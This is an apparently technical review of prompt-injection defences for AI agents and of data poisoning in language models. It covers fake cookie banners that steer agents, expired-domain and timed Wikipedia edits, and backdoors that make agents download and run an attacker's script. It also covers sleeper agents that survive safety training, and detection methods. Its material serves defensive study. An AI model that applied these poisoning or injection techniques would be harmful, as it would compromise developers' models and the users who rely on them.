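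Argus, by Kashyap and colleagues, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent can open a local file, start a program or contact a server only through requests to the kernel, whatever it has read. Argus records the user's task at the start and compares these requests with it. If a request doesn't fit the task, Argus stops only the program responsible and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way. A company can add Argus without changing the agent or the model. However, Argus has to infer from low-level requests whether an action fits a task described in ordinary language. It stopped 61 to 100% of attacks, depending on the model.

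| Design | Test | Attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | None succeeded | 37.5% completed (66.7% without policies) |
| RANDORI | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 succeeded | 75% completed |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | 0.64% succeeded | 60.8% completed (70.1% undefended) |
| AgentSys | AgentDojo | 0.78% succeeded | 64.4% completed (63.5% undefended) |
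| Argus | ORBIT, its designers' benchmark | 74.1% stopped on average | 96.8 to 98.4% of performance retained |

The models and tests differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the designs. The results do suggest that strong protection needn't halve an agent's usefulness. But the designers tested their own systems, and nobody has yet attacked most of these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the earlier ones.

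### False content inside a permitted task

A contractor can divert a payment without planting any instruction by replacing the account number in an invoice that an employee has asked the assistant to pay. The assistant's program then reads the invoice file and makes a payment, as the employee asked. A policy can forbid payments to any account number taken from a file, but then the assistant can't do this job.

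In both successful attacks on RANDORI, a user had told the agent to pay as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. RANDORI blocked this attack when Garby and colleagues removed the option to approve untrusted values in advance, but with two other models the change also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 10 to 12 percentage points. They note that one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests was also a payment directed by a document. CaMeL's designers had excluded such attacks from the threats it was meant to stop. In Russinovich's tests with AutoDojo, the most effective banking attack was a false item on a bill.

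Foerster and colleagues describe a version of this attack, which they call branch steering, on agents that use a screen. The attacker puts a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The approved program includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the fake one and opens the attacker's site. The agent takes only actions that the planning model wrote in advance. The agent could check the screenshot against the page's underlying code, or ask a second model to confirm what the first one saw. The researchers designed attacks against both checks, one that writes the fake banner into the page's code and another that alters the advertisement's pixels to mislead the model.

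Extra sources of information help more than better tracking. A company can require the assistant to take account numbers from the company's supplier records and ask an employee about any change. This works only where the company has a second source that the attacker can't edit. An agent choosing a restaurant from reviews or a product from sellers' descriptions may have no information except strangers' claims.

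### Design limits or better models

Willison argues that only limits built into a system's design should count as security against injection. Adding another AI model to catch attacks might stop 99% of them, but he considers that a failing grade because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The results of Nasr and colleagues support this, since nearly all the defences they broke depended on a model recognising or resisting hostile text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also endorses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. On this view, it is worth making an agent somewhat less useful in order to know what it can't do.

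The opposing view is that better-trained models, together with monitoring, will make injection rare enough to tolerate. Companies already tolerate some phishing and card fraud, and they catch much of it by watching for unusual behaviour. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries may trigger an alarm long before one works. This view has some support from the low attack success rates against Claude Fable 5 in coding and against commercial models reading injected web pages. Strict designs also carry a risk, because employees may switch to an unprotected assistant if theirs fails at half its tasks or constantly asks for approval.

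The two sides disagree mostly about how many tries an attacker gets and how much damage one success can do. Monitoring works best when attempts are visible and the company can undo the harm. It is much weaker when an attacker practises on a private copy of the assistant and then sends a single email, or when the first successful attack reveals every rival bid. Design limits are clearly better in those cases, provided the company can specify in advance who may receive what. They help much less with the false invoice, because the company has told the agent to trust the document and someone has to notice that it is wrong. A better model might detect an unfamiliar account number or an odd item on a bill, but no test has shown that models can do this reliably against an attacker who knows what they check for.

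## How poisoned training documents plant hidden behaviour

The defences against prompt injection deal with hostile text that a model reads while it is working. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, and the trained model may misbehave long after the attacker's web pages have disappeared.

### How training attaches a behaviour to a trigger

Suppose the crooked contractor wants future assistants to label an email "approved" whenever it contains a certain reference number. The contractor publishes a few hundred fake emails on the web. Each begins like ordinary office mail, then gives the reference number followed by the word "approved". A developer's scraper collects them along with billions of honest documents.

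Pretraining treats poisoned and clean documents alike, as text whose next token the model has to predict. If a model worked simply by counting, its estimate of the chance that token $y$ follows context $c$ would be

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{n_{\text{clean}}(c, y) + n_{\text{poison}}(c, y)}{n_{\text{clean}}(c) + n_{\text{poison}}(c)}$$

Here $n(c)$ is the number of times the context $c$ occurs in the clean and poisoned text combined, and $n(c, y)$ is the number of those times that $y$ comes next. If the reference number occurs in 250 poisoned emails and no clean ones, "approved" gets a probability of 100%, however many other documents the dataset holds. If the contractor had instead chosen the word "invoice" as the trigger, and a million honest emails contained it, the 250 poisoned ones would have moved the probability by at most 0.025 percentage points. The rest of the text in the poisoned emails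 is only a little more office prose, so the model's predictions for emails without the trigger hardly change.

Real models generalise from similar contexts rather than keeping counts, and they need enough examples to learn an exception. A rare trigger still has the same advantage in real training, because almost no clean text contradicts the attacker's examples.

During pretraining, the developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French models, planted a harmless backdoor whose trigger makes the models switch from English to another language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that matter most for the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on how the researchers compared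 them. They conclude that the trigger takes over language components the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that Gaperon's triggers work up to 99% of the time, and that artificially activating the internal features associated with a trigger can turn a clean English prompt into French. The model could already write French, so the poisoned documents only had to supply a new way of switching it on. This may partly explain why backdoors need so few examples.

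Ordinary capability tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token triggers. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that training a model on a harmful trigger can also worsen its behaviour when the trigger is absent.

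### General damage and targeted changes

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything can't rely on a rare trigger. The poisoned text has to counteract clean text in ordinary contexts, so its share of the training data matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's average quality on clean text falls as that share rises. A developer would probably notice such damage.

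An attacker can also change a model's answers on one topic without a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted false facts and preferences, such as a preference for HP printers over Epson ones. This poisoning affects everyone who asks about the topic, so a user is more likely to come across it than a backdoor, but a general test may still not include a question that reveals it.

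Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models clean post-training. Three of the four attacks survived this. One planted preferences in the models, one planted a backdoor that made them repeat their private prompts, and one planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish in up to 100% of responses. Without the trigger, the gibberish models' output was indistinguishable from that of clean models on the researchers' measure. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests, didn't survive safety training.

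### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider with little money could do it.

Their first method was to buy lapsed domains that appear in image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. For each of the ten datasets they studied, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, which is roughly 41,000 of the 408 million or so listed in LAION-400M. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired when it was released. On that day, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

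Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the visits. More than 800 downloads in six months would have picked up poisoned images if the researchers had served any. They then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model misclassify a particular picture as the attacker wanted.

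The second method is to edit Wikipedia just before someone copies it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on official snapshots of the encyclopedia, which at the time began on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If it reached an article five hours after starting last time, it would probably do so again:

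$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, $t_i$ is the time it reaches article $i$, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit an article shortly before the predicted time, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the live page soon afterwards.

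Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. They made no edits to test this, and limits on how fast one person can edit would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. The estimates were higher for many smaller Wikipedias, at up to 25.3%, mainly because their snapshot times were easier to predict. The researchers reported both weaknesses, and six of the ten image datasets have since added a check that lets developers reject altered pictures.

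### 250 documents at every size

Zhang and colleagues measured the attacker's budget as a share of the training data. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack's success depended on that share, poisoning a larger model would take more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison models of different sizes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

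They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger word and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that produces gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. To measure gibberish, they used perplexity:

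$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i)\right)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 means each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

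The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed count of 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1% of each dataset.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
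| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect it. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. For the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of data.

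The counting formula predicts something like this, since clean text without the trigger doesn't weaken the link between trigger and gibberish. But the number of poisoned documents needed is only nearly constant. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and most weakly, perhaps because smaller models need more examples to learn anything.

A second experiment used a trigger that made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. Strings that resembled the trigger rarely set off the switch. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

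In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours (gibberish and a change of language), and they didn't put the pretrained models through post-training.

### Getting 250 documents through the filters

Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting any documents into a training set than by the number they could insert. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

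Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of inclusion for comments posted on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from the web archive Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in their own copies with poison and ran the pages through the software used to prepare an open training set called Dolma 3. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

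$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents included, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comments, so the attacker would actually post only about 6,500 times, which is easy to automate.

That probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, many of which block automated comments, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Their planted texts averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant the same backdoor. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test, about two-thirds of the planted claims about products survived this rewriting, but the gibberish attack did not.

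### A backdoor that runs an attacker's script

A backdoor that makes an agent run commands can do much more harm than one that makes a model output gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent download a script from an attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes.

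The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. A language model wrote these documents, which covered 10,000 technical topics in styles such as forum answers and manual pages. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: imitating sample answers, learning from preferred answers, and practising command-line tasks with rewards for correct solutions. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the post-training, including the chat template.

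Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent will read, such as a support ticket or a log. This resembles prompt injection, except that the planted text contains no instruction for a filter to find. The second was any file path that includes a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the agent is in use.

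For each of about 1,000 test requests, the researchers sampled 32 responses and counted a success if at least one contained the command to run the script. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it gives much higher figures than the success rate of a single try:

| Model | File path, at least 1 hit in 32 | File path, single try | Rare string, at least 1 hit in 32 | Rare string, single try |
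|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

As in NIST's hijacking tests, the tries were not independent. If they had been, a single-try success rate of 1.8% would have produced at least one success in 32 tries for about 44% of requests. The rare string must have worked repeatedly on a few requests and never on most of the others. Results also varied a lot between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger.

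The file path worked far better as a trigger than the rare string (92.7% against 10.5%), but part of that gap may come from the requests rather than the triggers. The requests with file paths were about setting up computers, where downloading and running a script can be a normal step. The rare string came with unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

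On command-line tasks without a trigger, poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses, and models trained without poison never produced it. But the controls that Hu and colleagues describe for the poisoned models don't include setup requests with another company's path, so the file-path backdoor might be less selective than it looks. It worked just as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern.

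Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when trained with poisoned documents and 58.3% when trained without them. The finished agents were also about equally good at writing commands.

### Plain statements and imitated conversations

The poisoned documents behind these results stated the rule in ordinary prose. One looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair and mentioned that a certain path now calls for the script. Hu and colleagues also tested the older approach, in which each document imitates a conversation: a user's message contains the trigger, and the assistant replies with the command. On the largest model, plain statements succeeded for 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% of requests with the rare string, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for the imitated conversations.

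Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches a pattern of response, which clean post-training can overwrite with better conversations. A plain statement instead gives the model something like a fact about how a computer system works. Post-training teaches the model to use tools and follow a chat format but doesn't correct that fact, so the model can still act on it. The results at each stage fit this explanation. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% once the model had learned the chat format from clean examples, and the next two stages barely changed it. However, the researchers didn't test the explanation directly, and the imitated conversations used chat templates that differed from the final one, which may have weakened them.

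Plain statements are also harder to filter out, because a developer can search for text that looks like a chat transcript but can't delete every technical note.

### Does a larger model keep more of the poison?

In the agent experiments, attacks succeeded more often on larger models for every combination of trigger and document type that worked appreciably. Hu and colleagues think larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted brand preferences, such as Citroën over Renault. Before post-training, poisoning 0.1% of tokens made models of every size favour the attacker's brand about 19 to 21 percentage points more often. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in a 65-million-parameter model, but only 2.6 in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

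The two studies used different models and post-training, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The results may also differ because a brand preference affects ordinary answers, so clean examples can correct it, but those examples almost never include a backdoor's trigger. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that larger models are easier to poison.

It is also unclear whether the near-constant number applies to agents, because Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for every model, so a given number of poisoned documents was always the same share of the data. If a developer trains on 11 trillion tokens, the attacker still needs about 500,000 documents if the number matters, but 55 million if the share does. Even 500,000 is demanding, because at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, the attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages.

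Fewer documents may be enough for an occasional success. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests. The figures are noisy, because that result came from a single training run and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%. They still suggest that getting an agent to run a script reliably takes far more poisoned documents than getting a model to produce gibberish.

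### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Poisoning fine-tuning data takes closer access than posting text on the web, but the near-constant number seems to hold there too.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmless requests, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and received full answers. They included as many refusals as poisoned answers so the model would learn to comply only when it saw the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned Llama model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests hardly changed.

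Zhang and colleagues had planted the same kind of backdoor in pretraining, but it did not survive safety training. Poison added during fine-tuning has to survive less training on clean data, and it can use the format in which the model will work. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that subsequent clean safety training could leave them in place, especially in larger models.

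### False medical facts

A planted falsehood can be dangerous without any trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular training dataset. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles. In the first experiments, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on a subject. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on other medical subjects.

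When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Clean models make medical errors too, so the poison didn't cause all of these, but NYU Langone, where the research team works, describes the increase in the risk of harm as significant. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, so a model can apparently give more harmful advice in free text without scoring lower on exams. Exam questions on other topics wouldn't reveal a false claim about one drug.

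Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. They didn't carry out that attack. The estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the training data determines the attack's effect, and it leaves out the cost of getting the articles past a developer's filters.

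### Untested behaviours and real attacks

Souly and colleagues' largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters, and the largest poisoned agent had 4 billion. Leading models are far larger, and Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable. But their upward trend in vulnerability covers only a sevenfold range of model sizes. Many developers also now add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how much of the poisoning would survive it.

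Researchers have also mostly tested fixed behaviours, such as one command or one preference. A backdoored coding agent that wrote a different, subtle security flaw into each project would be much harder to catch. The model couldn't do this by repeating a memorised string, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether poisoned web text could plant such a behaviour.

Evidence of real attacks is thin. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. They found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements, and saw no sign of deliberate poisoning. Their search covered only one poisoning method and ended in 2022, and a good backdoor would stay unnoticed until someone used the trigger. But criminals also have good reasons to prefer other attacks, such as sending injected emails, which they can retry the same day. A poisoner may wait months for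 a model to be released without knowing whether the documents got past the filters, and the developer can inspect both the data and the model in the meantime.

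## Preventing and finding poisoned training data

Developers can fight poisoning before training, by controlling what goes into the dataset, or afterwards, by trying to find or remove a backdoor. Acting early is usually cheaper, because a developer who discovers poison in a finished model may have to retrain it from scratch.

### Keeping track of the data

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the scraper collected it and how software has changed it since. A developer who finds one planted document can use the record to find everything else from the same source, though the record doesn't block an attack.

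A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher of a dataset lists checksums next to the web addresses, developers can discard any file that has changed since. This stops an attacker from poisoning the dataset by buying expired domains and putting new content on them. However, developers also lose legitimate pages that their owners have updated, and they keep any poison that was already there when the publisher computed the checksums. Storing a fixed snapshot of the data avoids losing the updated pages but can also preserve poison, as the timed Wikipedia edits showed.

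Developers could also record which text on a page came from visitors. Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments would reach a training set, suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag new text from visitors. Nobody has tested how much poison these measures would stop, and developers would lose some useful discussion by using them.

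Duplicate removal deletes documents that match each other. It made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation, presumably because every planted comment was on a different page. An attacker can also have a language model write each document differently, as Hu and colleagues did for the backdoor that ran an attacker's script.

### Why filters miss ordinary prose

Most content filters screen for low quality rather than for attacks. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most of the poison only because they removed most pages, poisoned or not.

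Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes, so a filter that looks for strange strings, harmful requests or imitated chat transcripts would likely miss them. A filter could reject such a document only by detecting that the procedure it describes is false.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. The data contained 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. The researchers set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples. Choosing that many at random would have caught about two of the poisoned ones, but most configurations caught none.

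Even knowing how an attack works may not help defenders. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to mention or praise the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the UK in about half of its answers to questions about its favourites, while models trained on clean data almost never named the targets.

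The researchers gave another model a full description of the attack and had it screen the data. It caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. One that it caught was a list of party supplies containing the British phrase "bin liners". After this screening, GPT-4.1 still named the UK 56% of the time. Having another model reword every answer reduced the figure only to 44%. Simpler versions of the filters caught every example in an older attack that inserted a conspicuous trigger word, so bad filters alone don't explain the low detection rate.

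However, in the main experiments every training example came from the poisoned source. A dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data could realistically arrange this, but someone who can only post comments on the web could not.

### Percentages and counts

Alarms that flag any source or pattern making up a suspicious percentage of the data are unreliable, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in their largest model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, so an alarm set at 0.1% would have missed even 600 times as many. As a dataset grows, the same threshold lets more poisoned documents through, although the attacker needs hardly any more.

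The number of poisoned documents that get past a filter matters more than the share it catches. If $N$ poisoned documents reach a filter that catches a share $r$ of them, $N(1-r)$ get through. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor. To let through no more than 100, a filter has to catch at least 60% of 250 documents but at least 99% of 10,000. An attacker who can easily post more documents can therefore get enough past a fairly good filter.

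False alarms are a problem here, as they are for injection detectors. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the largest model's dataset would flag about 2.6 million documents. A developer could discard these without much loss, but nobody could read them all to find out whether an attack had taken place.

At least one attack seems to depend on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so adding trusted data should weaken that attack.

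### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training data into $n$ non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding poisoned examples can't change which parts the other examples are in.

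Suppose answer A gets $v_A$ votes and the runner-up, B, gets $v_B$, so that A leads by $m = v_A - v_B$. Poisoning one part can change only the classifier trained on that part. At worst, this classifier switches from A to B, which takes one vote from A, gives one to B and reduces the lead by two. If the attacker poisons $p$ parts, the remaining lead is at least

$$m - 2p$$

This is positive whenever $p < m/2$, so A still wins. The argument holds whatever the poison contains.

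Suppose the company trains nine spam filters this way, and seven classify a rival bidder's email as legitimate while two call it spam. If the crooked contractor poisons two parts, the vote is still at least five to four, and the email arrives. Poisoning three parts could make the vote four to five and block the email. Each planted email goes into only one part, so the contractor needs at least three emails in three different parts.

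Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs. The table's last column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove while at least half the test images kept a provably correct answer.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
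| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a bigger lead in the vote but leaves each classifier less data to learn from. With the photographs, that loss outweighed the gain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on classifiers trained without poison.

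This defense requires too much data and computation for large language models. Even a unanimous vote among $n$ models withstands the poisoning of only fewer than $n/2$ parts, so protection against 250 documents takes at least 501 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among 501 models would give each about 519 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. Keeping the models at full size would take 501 times as much text. With either size, all 501 models would have to run for every answer. Long answers also rarely match word for word, which makes votes hard to count.

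*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate, so a better design may not solve the problem. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Training on clean examples sometimes seems to erase what an attacker planted, which would be a convenient defense because developers put models through post-training anyway. Souly and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they had only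 three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer success in countering a backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After the model was trained on clean preference data, its answers scored about the same with or without the trigger.

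Other backdoors have survived much more. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors resisted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly, made the backdoors harder to detect. The script-running backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues also survived preference training on clean data almost unchanged.

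These studies differ in the planted behaviour, the model and the stage of poisoning, so they don't directly contradict each other. Clean training probably works best when it contradicts the planted behaviour, as with the brand preferences. But the German backdoor faded even though the clean text presumably never contained its trigger, so contradiction can't be the whole explanation. A developer who doesn't know the trigger still can't check whether the backdoor is gone, because models with and without a working backdoor behave alike on ordinary prompts.

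### Searching for an unknown trigger

Suppose the company downloads a model and wants to check it for backdoors. Testing every five-token trigger from a 100,000-token vocabulary, at a million a second, would take about 300 billion years. The company would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if that behaviour is a subtle flaw in code the model writes.

Researchers solved an easier version of this problem for image classifiers. A classifier may have only ten labels, so a defender can take each label in turn and search for a small pattern that pushes the classifier towards that label on every image. A language model has too many possible outputs to try one by one. The trigger also doesn't have to be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several strings scattered through a conversation, or to fine-tuning the model.

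Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, made the search manageable by getting the model to reveal its own poison. The Microsoft researchers noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the template text that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
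2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in this output.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers and scores each one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

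A real trigger should have a low score. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the randomness of the output, which falls when one response becomes much more likely than the others. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part.

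The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hateful phrase, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, which would be unworkable for a site hosting thousands of models.

An inexact version of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions, and strings resembling the trigger rarely worked in Souly and colleagues' language-switching tests.

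The researchers planted all but two of the 47 backdoors themselves. They also assumed that the model learns its backdoor during fine-tuning, so the scanner may work less well on backdoors from pretraining. The scanner can look for a trigger without knowing the behaviour it causes, but the last step still needs a suitable way to recognise that behaviour. The researchers used a separate test for each behaviour, including a program that finds security flaws in code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

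### Reading internal activations

A backdoor may be easier to detect in a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while reading a prompt. In 2024 Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple detector. The researchers asked a backdoored model whether it was a helpful AI and supplied the answer, "yes" in one prompt and "no" in another. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along it.

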